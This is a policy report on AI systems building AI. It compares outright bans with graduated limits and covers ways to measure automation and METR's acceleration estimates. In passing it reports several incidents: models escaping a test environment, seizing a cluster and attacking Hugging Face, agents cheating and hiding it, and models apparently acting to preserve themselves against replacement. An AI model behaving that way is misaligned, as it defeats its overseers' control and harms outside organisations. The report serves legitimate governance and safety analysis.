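# Outright bans and graduated limits on AI autonomy in AI development

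## How AI takes part in building AI, and what a limit could restrict

Companies that build advanced AI now use their own AI systems to help build the next ones. In automated AI research, AI systems do part or all of the research and engineering aimed at building better AI systems. The work ranges from fixing a bug in training code to planning and running experiments for days. Governments, researchers and the companies disagree about how much automated AI research to allow and what sort of rule should limit it.

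The idea of AI building AI is decades older than the practice. I. J. Good, an early computer scientist, wrote in 1964 that the first machine smarter than people would bring on an "intelligence explosion". *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), the report of an expert workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, starts from Good's remark and then describes a more mundane present, in which researchers at leading companies use the newest model, often before its public release, because it saves them hours.

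Good's prediction depends on recursive self-improvement, a process in which AI systems produce better AI systems, which then produce still better ones. In this broad sense, recursive self-improvement is already ordinary work at the leading companies. *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026 by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, reserves the term for a system that can design and develop its own successor fully autonomously, which does not yet exist. It is clearer to use the term for the broad process and to call the extreme case a closed loop, meaning AI development that needs no human decision between one improvement and the next.

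### How a frontier model gets made

A frontier model is one of the most capable models of its day. Nearly everything outsiders know about who does what in making one comes from the companies, chiefly Anthropic's June account and OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026). Such disclosures are quite detailed, though Toner and colleagues call them patchy and voluntary.

AI development begins with choosing what to try, such as a new training method or a possible fix for a weakness in the current model. People still make this choice. OpenAI states that its staff set research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. When the company sorted the output of its coding agents (AI systems that write and run code over many steps) by type of work, high-level planning made up a minimal fraction.

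Smaller choices within a project less clearly depend on humans. Anthropic took 129 moments from real work sessions in which a researcher had started down an unproductive path, and asked various Claude models what they would do next. Another Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model or the human had the better idea. It preferred the idea from Anthropic's best model of November 2025 51% of the time, and that from its best model of April 2026 64% of the time. This selection favors the models, because the human had gone wrong in every case. On 127 other moments, where the researcher had made a strong move, the models' ideas were judged better only about 20% of the time. The test is therefore good evidence that newer models make these choices better than older ones, but only weak evidence that they outperform researchers.

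The next step is to turn the idea into code, and AI now writes most of that code. At Anthropic, engineers supply a goal and Claude can usually work out how to reach it. People review the result, and an automated Claude reviewer now also reads each proposed change before it enters the company's codebase. Even so, Anthropic reports that human review has become a bottleneck. A rule that requires "human review" of AI-written code therefore needs to specify how much a person must read.

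AI systems seem strongest at running experiments when someone has set the goal. Anthropic tests each new Claude model by having it make the training code for a small AI model run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speed-up of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a speed-up of 4 times. Anthropic warns against treating these figures as real-world training gains, because they depend on how inefficient the starting code is.

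A more open-ended trial asked Claude agents to research whether a weaker AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one, a problem in AI safety. The score was the share of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours, at a cost of roughly $18,000 in computing power. The agents designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric, and the result did not carry over cleanly to production-scale models. OpenAI's figures from everyday work show that, over six months, more than half of the successful agent tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

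According to Toner and colleagues, developers use language models as judges to filter training data at massive scale and to grade solutions to problems. Models also write training material. One company employee at the workshop described using internal AI tools to generate around a thousand reinforcement learning environments, the practice worlds in which a later model would train, far more than he could have built by hand. AI already shapes its successors rather directly in this way, and it seems unlikely that anyone inspects each environment closely.

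Pretraining is the long and expensive run in which a model learns to predict text and other material from enormous amounts of data. AI mostly helps with maintenance. When a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs at Anthropic, an engineer gave Claude access to the cluster and little else. In about two hours, Claude found the obscure debugging flag responsible and confirmed a fix. People decide whether and when a run starts. In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had postponed pretraining its next model from November to January to improve its safeguards, as reported in The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself*.

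In reinforcement learning, which comes next, the model attempts tasks and receives a score for each attempt. Training then shifts it towards whatever scored well. AI systems can supply both the tasks and the scores, so a person may see only summaries of what the new model learned to do. People can still stop the run. In the summer of 2026, after its agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment.

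Evaluation tests what the model can do and how it behaves. AI judges do much of the grading too, while people decide what a result means and whether it is good enough. The last step is deployment, usually inside the company before any public release. Internal use matters most for this subject because that is when a new model can start work on its replacement.

AI research does not divide neatly into these stages. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in the field, considered organising its list of AI research tasks by training stage but decided against it. Epoch AI's *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* (2026) explains that some tasks, such as writing experiment code, occur in several stages, and others fit none. Epoch AI instead sorted its sixty-odd tasks into six kinds of activity: deciding, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. Someone drafting a limit can apply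 it to a stage or to an activity, and the two will restrict different work.

### Assistance, supervised work and the closed loop

Epoch AI also rates each task from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI does the whole task with little or no human involvement. Three degrees of autonomy are enough for setting limits.

With AI assistance, the AI may speed up parts of a task or do large parts of it under close direction, but a person makes the decisions and combines the results. This covers Epoch AI's ratings from 1 to 3. In AI-led work under supervision, rated 4, the AI completes most of a task from a general request while a person watches, corrects and approves. The hunt for the debugging flag is a fair example. In a closed loop, a model would propose a change to training, test it, train a successor and set that successor to work on the next change, without needing anyone's approval at any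 step.

Epoch AI's scale rates individual tasks, whereas whether a loop is closed depends on the whole chain. A developer could fully automate fifty tasks and still not have a closed loop, as long as a person had to decide whether to train the next model. That decision might be a weak check, though, if everything the person knew about the model came from other models.

Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) make a similar division in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of 1,250 papers, based on who validates an improvement. In the first group, a person reviews every change. In the second, an automatic signal guides the work while a person audits outcomes and controls deployment. In the third, no person is involved. Nearly all the surveyed papers fall in the second group. They also distinguish bounded self-refinement, which improves a system against a fixed, external standard, from open-ended self-improvement,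 which also changes the standard. Claude's attempts to speed up training code can run for hours without human involvement but remain bounded, because Anthropic fixed the goal and the correctness checks beforehand. A ban on every automated loop would prohibit this fairly harmless work along with dangerous open-ended self-improvement.

Anthropic and OpenAI both say that their AI does not yet develop new AI without people. Anthropic reported in September that Claude led about a quarter of its AI research and development but did not work fully autonomously in any of the areas measured, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. On 30 November Amodei repeated that models cannot yet build their successors without human intervention and understanding, though he thought they might manage it "in the near future". OpenAI's September report says that people still set priorities, and that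 the company does not yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely. Fortune (2026) observed that OpenAI "was careful to stress" that humans remain in charge.

These accounts come from the companies, which have incentives both to reassure regulators and to impress investors. Some outsiders think even the cautious version is exaggerated. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa, quoted in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself*, sees the growth in AI-written code as a sign of a helpful tool, but not of a "great leap". He and the companies agree that no closed loop exists today.

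### The harms that limits are meant to prevent

One possible harm is a successor whose aims nobody has checked. Developers already struggle to control the behaviour of new models. Fist and Khan of the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, recount that in July 2026 instances of unreleased OpenAI models worked together to break out of a test environment, took over a company computing cluster and attacked outside organisations, including the AI platform Hugging Face. Such models would have had far more opportunity to do damage if they had been in charge of training their replacements. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) says that AI systems could sabotage experiments in alignment (the effort to make AI pursue what its developers intend) or poison the training of future models. Anthropic raises the slower possibility that today's rare misbehaviour compounds from one model to the next while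 people understand it less and less.

Progress could also outpace oversight. Even a perfectly obedient model can give dangerous help to the wrong person, and defences take time to build. Fist and Khan use the example of engineered viruses, because a population can't be protected as quickly as a software flaw can be patched. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues for slowing down mostly on these grounds, so that risk prevention can keep up with capabilities. Whether automation would speed progress that much is disputed.

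Another worry is that power could become concentrated in whoever is ahead. Companies appear to use their best models internally for weeks to months before release. If progress sped up, the same delay would give insiders a much larger lead in capability over everyone else, and one company might gain a large advantage in cyber operations or persuasion, or make a great deal of money. Fist and Khan admit that this worry is still speculative.

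Participants in the Georgetown workshop disagreed widely about how likely these harms are, though most accepted that the extreme scenarios were possible and worth preparing for. The harms also have different triggers. Unchecked aims are most dangerous when humans no longer make decisions in the development process, so a rule against closed loops addresses them directly. Fast progress and concentrated power can occur without a closed loop. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, objected in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic's risk assessment overlooked how much AI research might accelerate before it was fully automated. A rule that takes effect only at full automation may therefore come too late to address fast progress or concentrated power.

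### The kinds of limit

Six kinds of rule recur in the debate:

- An outright ban forbids a defined activity entirely, or until someone with authority permits it.
- An autonomy cap sets a ceiling on the share of AI research work that AI systems may complete without a human decision.
- A stage restriction limits what AI may do on its own at particular steps, for example by barring a model from grading the tests that its successor must pass.
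- A waiting period sets a minimum time before a developer may use a new model to develop its successor.
- A rate limit puts a ceiling on how much capability, or an input such as compute, may grow in a given time.
- A checkpoint halts work until a named person or body has made a decision and recorded it.

All of these except the ban are usually graduated limits, which allow an activity up to some amount, speed or stage and tighten gradually. Real proposals combine several kinds of limit. Amodei's outline for legislation includes risk assessments before training or internal use, a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, and safety thresholds that a company must meet before going further, as summarised in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn It's Not Enough* (2026). Anthropic itself has adopted a 14-day wait.

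The same article reports a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that would permanently outlaw "superintelligent" AI. That ban concerns what a finished model can do, whereas a ban on closed loops, like any limit on the development process, concerns how the developer made it. A very dangerous model would satisfy every process rule if people built it by hand, and a weak model would pass every capability test even if it came from a closed loop.

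Process limits can also take effect earlier than limits that depend on testing a model. Nobody can test a model before it exists, and by the time it is tested at public release, it may have spent months working on its successor. Amodei (2026) gives a reason for wanting earlier limits in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, where he writes that whether people lose control of a model depends partly on how carefully its developers train it and how well they can look inside it. Good test scores on a finished model do not establish either of these.

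Process limits are harder to check from outside than capability limits. An independent tester with access to a model can measure its capabilities directly, but an inspector needs the developer's internal records to learn who made which decision during development. Anthropic had to go through Slack messages and other internal documents to estimate Claude's share of the company's research.

Process limits are economically attractive because they need not affect the use of AI elsewhere. The Institute for Progress proposes specifying which automated research activities carry severe risks, setting thresholds for them, and encouraging companies that cross a threshold to move people and compute into safety work or new applications. OpenAI's experience in August suggests that the encouragement would have to be strong. After the company restricted work on its Astra model on security grounds, the compute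 allotted to Astra-class reinforcement learning fell by 59.2% in a week, but increased allocations to other classes of model offset about 85% of the drop, so most of the compute stayed in model training.

A process limit often needs a capability test. For example, a waiting period for "powerful new models" restricts how developers use a model, but someone must first decide which models are powerful enough to count.

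## Measuring how much of the work AI does on its own

Anyone enforcing a limit on automated AI research has to measure AI's share of the work, and different measures can give very different results. Suppose a laboratory completes work in one quarter that would have taken human experts 100,000 hours. Its AI agents produce 70,000 of those expert-hours, including 20,000 in which no human made a decision. The agents also use 50% of the compute for experiments and choose 10% of the projects.

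AI's share at this laboratory is therefore 70% measured by output, 20% by output that no human decided on, 50% by resources and 10% by choice of direction. All four figures are correct, so a company could truthfully report 10% to look cautious or 70% to impress investors. Whether the laboratory had broken an autonomy cap would depend on which measure the cap was based on.

Expert-hours are also unreliable, because someone has to estimate how long an expert would have needed, and agents do plenty of work that nobody would have paid an expert to do. If the agents added another 100,000 expert-hours of low-value experiments and people did the same work as before, the agents' share of output would rise from 70% to 85%.

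*Measuring AI R&D Automation*, which Alan Chan and colleagues published in March 2026, proposes fourteen metrics, ranging from test scores and staff surveys to accounting data and lists of what AI systems may do without approval. For each metric, it covers how to collect the data, how feasible that is, how the metric could go wrong and how commercially sensitive the data are. It recommends using the metrics together because none tracks automation perfectly. Companies would collect most of the data themselves, and they might understate automation if they feared governments would intervene.

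### Code and tasks

A company can calculate AI's share of its new code from its version-control records by dividing the code AI wrote by all the code added in the same period. Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code it merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. Outsiders can't check this figure without the records. The company also needs a rule for counting code that a person and a model wrote together, and companies with different rules would get different shares from the same work.

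An accurate figure for the share of code written by AI can still be badly misleading, because writing code is only part of research. If coding took 40% of a project's time and AI made it instantaneous, the other 60% would take as long as before, so the project would go only about 1.7 times as fast, even though AI wrote all of the code. This is an example of Amdahl's law, which holds that the gain from speeding up one part of a process is limited by the time the other parts take. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* applies the law to Anthropic's bottleneck in code review.

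The amount of code is no better a guide to progress. Anthropic says its engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did between 2021 and 2025. In a note, METR argues from this figure that AI plausibly makes the company's researchers more than twice as productive, which is much less than the eightfold increase in code.

Counting tasks measures something closer to what most limits restrict. Anthropic's estimate that Claude leads about a quarter of its AI research comes from a prototype R&D Automation Index, published in September 2026. Anthropic used its own models to rate records of its work on Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0 to AL5. According to Mint, the share of work at AL4, where AI leads under supervision, rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. More than 90% was at AL3 or above, meaning AI at least collaborated closely with a person, and none was at AL5.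 Anthropic plans to publish such figures regularly but doesn't seem to have released any more yet.

The same index could therefore support a headline of over 90%, 26% or 0%. A rule about work done without any human decision would use something like the 0% figure, while most news coverage was about the 26%. The 26% also depends heavily on where the line between AL3 and AL4 is drawn. At least 64% of the work was at AL3 in August, so a modest improvement in the models, or a slightly more generous rater, could move a lot of work across the line at once. The rise since February is probably real, but it doesn't mean that Claude became 26 times as autonomous.

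Using Claude to rate Claude's work is an obvious weakness. Anthropic acknowledges this, and Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* also reports the company's caveat that no standard method exists yet. The models might overstate AI's share of the work by giving too much credit to work that resembles their own, or understate it by missing work that agents finished without anyone mentioning it on Slack. An outside reviewer could test for overstatement by having people rate a random sample of the same records and publishing how often they agreed with Claude.

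Measuring AI's share of the work also requires agreement on what counts as the total work. Epoch AI suggests that developers could use its task list to classify their internal usage logs, for instance by separating "writing experiment code" from "deciding what experiment to run next". A common list would make companies easier to compare. It would not settle how much each task should count, and a simple tally would count fixing formatting the same as designing a training run.

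### Researchers' time and their own estimates

Another approach is to measure how researchers spend their time. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* proposes software that would track what is on a researcher's screen, sort it into activities and report the average share of time spent on each. If researchers spent less time designing experiments and writing code, and more time directing agents and checking their output, that would be strong evidence of automation. The employer would hold the data, and staff might reasonably object to the tracking. The software would also miss thinking done away from the computer, and it would count an hour of exhausting review the same as an hour of skimming.

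Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* summarises figures Anthropic has published on working hours. Agents' working hours passed human working hours in March 2026. By August, the agents that employees directed interactively were working six times as many hours as the employees. Agents spend around 80% of their session time waiting for a person to respond. If the sixfold figure includes waiting, the agents were active for only about 1.2 hours per human hour. Anyone drafting a limit on agent hours would have to specify whether waiting counts.

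The share of interactive AI sessions that people spent setting up, directing and supervising AI systems also grew, from 10% in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026. Counting only agent hours would leave out this work, although much of it is the human involvement that a limit would be meant to preserve.

A much easier method is to ask researchers how much AI helps them. In a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic research staff, as summarised by gentic.news, the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview. By October, staff using the company's most capable internal model estimated that they were around 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. The October estimates came from informal Slack polls and interviews.

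Answers like these are poor evidence of how fast the company is moving. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic survey and objected to the sample size, the framing and the coarseness of the questions. It also pointed to its own research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers. Even if a researcher's answer is accurate, they might be 12 times as productive at some tasks and still spend the week waiting for compute or a colleague's decision. Surveys seem more useful for comparing teams, such as safety and pretraining, when everyone answers the same questions.

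### Spending and compute

A measure that auditors could check more easily is the capital share of research spending. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* defines it as:

capital share = (compute costs for R&D ÷ total R&D spending) × 100

A company's spending can help measure how much of the work AI does, on the assumption that money moves from salaries to compute as AI takes over work from people. Total spending includes labour, compute and everything else. The company's finance department already has the numbers, and existing tax definitions of research could help make them comparable across companies.

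Spending also shifts to compute for other reasons. A laboratory that used no agents but spent $900 million on training runs and $100 million on everything else would have a capital share of 90%. If the price of compute then halved and the laboratory bought the same amount, its capital share would drop to about 82% with no change in who did the work. The capital share may be a helpful background indicator, but it would be a bad basis for a limit on autonomy.

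Breaking down compute by use is more informative than the total alone. A company would report how much went to each use: pretraining, later training, evaluation, experiments, internal inference (running models for its own staff and agents) and service to customers. If internal inference grew faster than customer use, automation would explain the increase better than business growth would. Companies track compute closely because it is expensive, but they guard the figures, and many stopped disclosing pretraining compute in 2024. Categories also differ between companies. A more efficient model would do the same research with less compute, so the agents' share could fall even if they did as much work.

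It also matters whether the rule counts the compute agents run on or the compute their experiments use. The invented laboratory's 50% refers to experiment compute. One agent that launches a large training run could use more of this than a thousand agents fixing bugs, even if a person ordered the run and the agent only typed the command.

Anthropic's figures show that a company can make at least some of these distinctions. Business Today reports that during one sample week in July, about 6% of Anthropic's compute for AI research and development went to safety work. For AI-driven research, the share was about 12%. To calculate the second figure, Anthropic must have separated the compute used for AI-driven research from the rest, so an inspector could presumably ask for the same breakdown.

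### Who makes the decisions

An agent that writes 80% of the code for someone else's project has less control over AI development than one that picks the project. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* proposes surveying staff about each high-stakes decision, such as launching a training run or dividing compute between teams. Staff would record whether AI had suggested the options, supplied the analysis or made a recommendation that they adopted largely unchanged. Companies could add the survey to the sign-offs they already require. The answers would be subjective, though, and staff might have reasons to play down how much they relied on a model.

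Asking about influence matters because the final choice can be a small part of a decision. Agents choose 10% of projects at the hypothetical laboratory. If they also wrote the shortlists from which people chose the other 90%, the 10% figure would greatly understate their role.

The paper also proposes permission lists, which would set out what AI systems may do and what approval each action needs, such as whether an agent may change production code or start a training run by itself. Companies that use agents must already make these choices, so writing them down should be fairly easy. But a list records policy, which may differ from practice. If the invented laboratory required someone to click "approve" for each of the 20,000 expert-hours that currently involve no human decision, its recorded autonomous share would fall to zero, even if nobody read what they approved.

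A workable measure of autonomy also has to specify which decisions count, because a "decision" can be almost any size. Mint reports that Anthropic analysed more than a billion decisions by its research and engineering agents in August. An automated monitor checked every action before it took effect and blocked about one in 47,000. A separate system escalated about 50 cases a week to people. Employees were supervising many of these agents in other ways, but clearly nobody approved a billion actions one by one. If every agent action counts, nearly all of them happened without a human decision, yet Anthropic's index puts fully autonomous work at zero.

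*Measuring AI R&D Automation* raises a problem with all its metrics that even a good set of decisions doesn't solve. AI might do almost every task while people still set the research direction, and the speed of those people might still limit progress. Automating the direction-setting could then speed up progress dramatically while barely changing the measured share of work AI does.

### The speed-up due to AI

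The quantity most relevant to the worry that progress will outrun oversight is how much AI speeds up AI research. Estimating it requires choosing a measure of capability, comparing the recent rate of improvement with an earlier one, and working out how much of the change AI caused.

The measure of capability could be compute efficiency, meaning how much less compute developers need each year to reach the same score. If they need half as much as a year ago, efficiency has doubled. But the measured gain depends on the scale of training. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* cites a comparison of two model designs in which the newer one was 6.3 times as efficient at a small amount of training compute and 26 times as efficient at thirty times that amount.

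Anthropic reported in August that AI had significantly sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, contrasts this with the private version of the same risk report, in which the company's central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered an overall factor above 2 plausible. METR, which read the private version, calculated that one of the leading indicators implied 1.97. The difference from 2 is tiny compared with the uncertainty in these estimates, so the public version would have given readers too firm an impression. METR judged that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

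METR published a newer and more independent estimate in November, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The equivalent of two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks at the company, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, compute, headcount and AI use. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR thinks Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, and would not be surprised if the true multiple were near 1.3 or 3.

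The benchmark analysis used Anthropic's in-house version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score per model. Scores since October 2025 had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable choices in the analysis gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR suggests this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

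Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* reports METR's caution that progress during the baseline period, 2023 to 2025, may have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast. The index also covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the real improvement.

Outsiders could not have made the same estimate from released models. The blogger thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone fit a single jump at Claude Mythos with no other change in the trend. Adding recent internal models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to about 1.9 and made that interpretation much harder to defend.

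Attributing the acceleration to AI is harder still. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it. According to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR also considered hiring, new data and a research breakthrough, and concluded that these might have started the acceleration but couldn't explain why it had lasted. METR's best guess was that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

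This percentage matters a great deal to anyone drafting a rule. If the pace has doubled and AI is responsible for four-fifths of the increase, then on a simple additive reading, AI alone would have raised the pace to 1.8 times the old rate. That would not meet a threshold that requires AI alone to double the pace, but it would meet one that requires the pace to double mostly because of AI. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reads the doubling threshold in Anthropic's safety policy in roughly the second way and thinks the company has already crossed it. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.

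The public cannot check the attribution, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In a response reported in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that this makes METR's work harder to verify, but argues that the details are commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster. That is a serious reason to keep them from competitors, but not from a regulator. To base a limit on the speed-up due to AI, a government would need at least the access that METR had, and someone other than the company would have to decide what is confidential.

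## The arguments for an outright ban and for graduated limits

Many of these measurement problems arise because a limit depends on a quantity, such as AI's share of the work or the speed of progress. A ban on closed loops seems to avoid them, since an inspector would only need to check whether people still made the decisions between one model and the next. Supporters of a ban value this simplicity and think the possible harm is too severe to approach gradually. Supporters of graduated limits reply that the line is much less clear than it looks, and that a ban would prohibit a lot of useful work.

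### Whether the line is simple

The classic argument for simple limits comes from the economist Thomas Schelling. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), he asked people where and when they would try to meet someone in New York if the two could not communicate. Most chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. These choices worked because they stood out, so each person could expect the other to pick them. Economists call such a choice a focal point.

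Schelling used the same idea to explain why armies in the Second World War largely refrained from using poison gas, with little explicit bargaining. "Some gas" would have raised questions about how much, where and against whom. He listed possible compromises, such as gas only against soldiers, only by defending forces or only after a warning. Some of these might have been sensible, but enemies who could only guess at each other's intentions were unlikely to settle on the same one. "No gas" was the limit that each side could expect the other to recognise.

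For AI, the parties would be rival companies and perhaps rival governments. If they agreed to cap autonomous research at 30% of the total, they would also have to agree on what to count and trust each other's counts. A rule that no AI system may build its successor unsupervised would not require a count, because a single confirmed case would be a violation.

A complete ban is also harder to weaken through negotiation. Once a rule allows some of an activity, any limit looks arbitrary, and companies have an incentive to ask for slightly more. In October, Anthropic took a draft bill to US lawmakers that would have let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. These figures come from a Politico report quoted in *We cannot under any circumstances let AI firms govern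 the future* (Merchant, 2026). It is hard to see why the casualty threshold should be 50 rather than 20 or 500, and a lobbyist could argue for any of them.

The best reply is that the simple line is not the one people want. The AI equivalent of "no gas" would be "no AI in AI research", which would outlaw what every leading company already does. In a passage reproduced in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), Amodei objects that people treat self-improvement as all or nothing when it is a broad spectrum. The spectrum runs from mundane work that AI models have done for years, such as making the arithmetic on chips more efficient, to the closed loop.

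A ban on closed loops applies only to the far end of this spectrum. It is closer to "no gas without warning" than to "no gas", because whether a company has broken it depends on the circumstances, such as how much a person understood before approving the next step. People could also bargain over the definition of a closed loop, just as they bargain over a percentage. This seriously weakens the argument from focal points but doesn't defeat it, because a government could attach the ban to a visible event. For instance, it could forbid training a frontier model without a named person's approval. Inspectors could easily check whether the approval existed, though not whether the person had thought about it.

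### Harm that nobody can undo

The strongest argument for a ban is probably that an overly strict ban would be easier to correct than an overly loose limit. Graduated limits tighten as people learn from mistakes, which works only if the mistakes are survivable. If a company lost control of a system that could build better versions of itself, there might be no chance to correct the rule afterwards, whereas a ban that turned out to be too strict could be lifted the following year.

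Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, compares AI companies to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. Slowing from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour is little help if the driver doesn't know where the edge is, so the driver should stop. But if there are warning signs before the edge, a slower driver has more time to read them. The two sides disagree largely about whether there will be such signs in AI development, and whether companies would act on them.

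Delay can also do permanent harm. Amodei writes in his September essay that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. He also fears that authoritarian states could gain the lead while democratic ones wait. Both are strong objections to stopping AI development altogether, but weaker objections to a ban on closed loops, which would still let companies do supervised research and sell their existing models. How much such a ban would delay medicine depends on how much faster a closed loop would be than AI research with people still in charge, and nobody has measured that.

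The incidents of 2026, including the attack on Hugging Face, made the argument from irreversibility much less abstract. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, told the UN Security Council in September that agents had cheated on their tasks and altered their answers to hide it (*Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*). He stressed that many independent experts had validated these reports.

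Earlier that month, Bengio had argued in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* that such behaviour may follow from how companies train their models. In pretraining, models imitate text written by people with goals of their own, and reinforcement learning can reward them for deceiving or flattering the people who score their answers. Staying in operation and gaining control are useful for almost any goal, so a model may behave as if it wanted them even though nobody trained it to. Bengio cites cases in which models seemed to act to preserve themselves after finding out that a new version would replace them.

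Bengio presents these explanations as hypotheses, but if they are right, more capable models will pursue unintended goals more effectively unless training changes. A developer who can't predict what an agent will do during a test has little basis for vouching for a successor that the agent trains.

The incidents are nonetheless indirect evidence about self-improvement, because none of the agents built a new frontier model. They show that developers' controls failed, but not what a closed loop would have produced. Amodei takes the incidents extremely seriously and worries that within 6 to 12 months, a similar swarm of agents could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He still argues for slower development with outside evaluators rather than a halt. Bengio's case relies less on predicting disaster than on placing the burden of proof on developers.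 He told the Security Council that they should have to demonstrate to independent experts that a system is safe to train. Under that standard, uncertainty about the incidents is a reason to withhold permission.

### What a ban would forbid

A simple, broad ban on autonomous AI research would also block research that makes AI safer. Claude agents designed all their own experiments when they studied how a weak model can supervise a stronger one, and such a ban could have stopped that work. Automated safety research may matter more as models improve, since human researchers will have more behaviour to check in less time. Amodei also expects well-built AI to be among the best defences against AI that someone builds carelessly or misuses.

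A ban could exempt safety research. Anthropic already exempts safety work from its own 14-day wait, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a reposted news article. But the same result can often advance both safety and capabilities. For example, a method that helps a model follow its developer's intentions may also make it better at long research tasks. The company applying for the exemption would also be the one describing the project. An exemption based on the purpose of research therefore needs an outside reviewer, which brings back some of the judgement that a ban was supposed to avoid.

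Some advocates want a ban that covers far more than closed loops. *Why a research ban?* argues that research into more powerful and efficient AI algorithms should be illegal, whoever does it. The piece appears on the companion site to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). A single 2017 paper introduced the design behind today's language models. If another breakthrough let people train dangerous systems on ordinary computers, governments would need far more intrusive measures to stop them, and those measures would fail sooner.

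Narrower bans would still let human researchers find the dangerous algorithm without a closed loop, and once published, it could spread everywhere. MIRI's proposal addresses this weakness, but it would also restrict liberty and science much more. The page says that no law can stop people thinking, but estimates that a ban on publishing such algorithms would deter perhaps 99.9% of people and nearly all corporations. It gives no evidence for that figure. Even if the figure is about right, the remaining 0.1% could include a well-funded government, which police can't deal with as they would a hobbyist.

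### Rules, standards and the cost of mistakes

Legal scholars have studied a more general version of this choice. In *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), Louis Kaplow of Harvard Law School distinguished rules from standards by when the content of the law is decided. A rule specifies what is forbidden before people act, as a speed limit of 55 miles per hour does. A standard, such as a prohibition on driving at an excessive speed, leaves much of that decision to whoever judges the case afterward.

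Rules usually cost more to write than standards, because lawmakers have to gather the information and make the decisions in advance. Standards cost more to use, because the people subject to them and the people enforcing them have to work out what they mean each time. If a rule costs $10 million to write and $50,000 per case to apply, and a standard costs $1 million to write and $500,000 per case to apply, their total costs are equal at 20 cases, and the rule is cheaper beyond that. Kaplow therefore favours rules for frequent, similar conduct, and standards for conduct that is rare or varied.

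AI development involves both rare and frequent decisions. A company trains only a few new frontier models a year, so a government could examine each decision to start training one. The same company's agents take an enormous number of smaller actions, too many for anyone to judge each from scratch. It would make sense to set fixed rules for everyday agent permissions and to judge more closely the few decisions that lead to a new model.

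Kaplow's distinction between rules and standards is easy to misapply here, because graduated limits can be rules too. A 60-day wait is a rule, just as a ban is, but an agency's power to lengthen the wait when it sees fit is a standard. Rules can also be complex. A ban with twenty exemptions is still a rule, but it lacks most of the clarity that makes a ban attractive. Kaplow also had in mind courts that often judge conduct after it has happened. When the harm might be irreversible, the judgement has to come first, so the practical alternative to a ban is usually a reviewer who approves or refuses projects beforehand.

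An invented example helps show how good that reviewer has to be. Suppose companies ask to run research projects in which AI systems work without human decisions, and one project in 100 is dangerous. A safe project produces 1 unit of benefit, and a dangerous one does 1,000 units of harm if it goes ahead. The reviewer wrongly refuses 20% of the safe projects and wrongly approves a fraction *m* of the dangerous ones.

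A ban gives up the value of every safe project, so its expected loss per request is:

0.99 × 1 = 0.99

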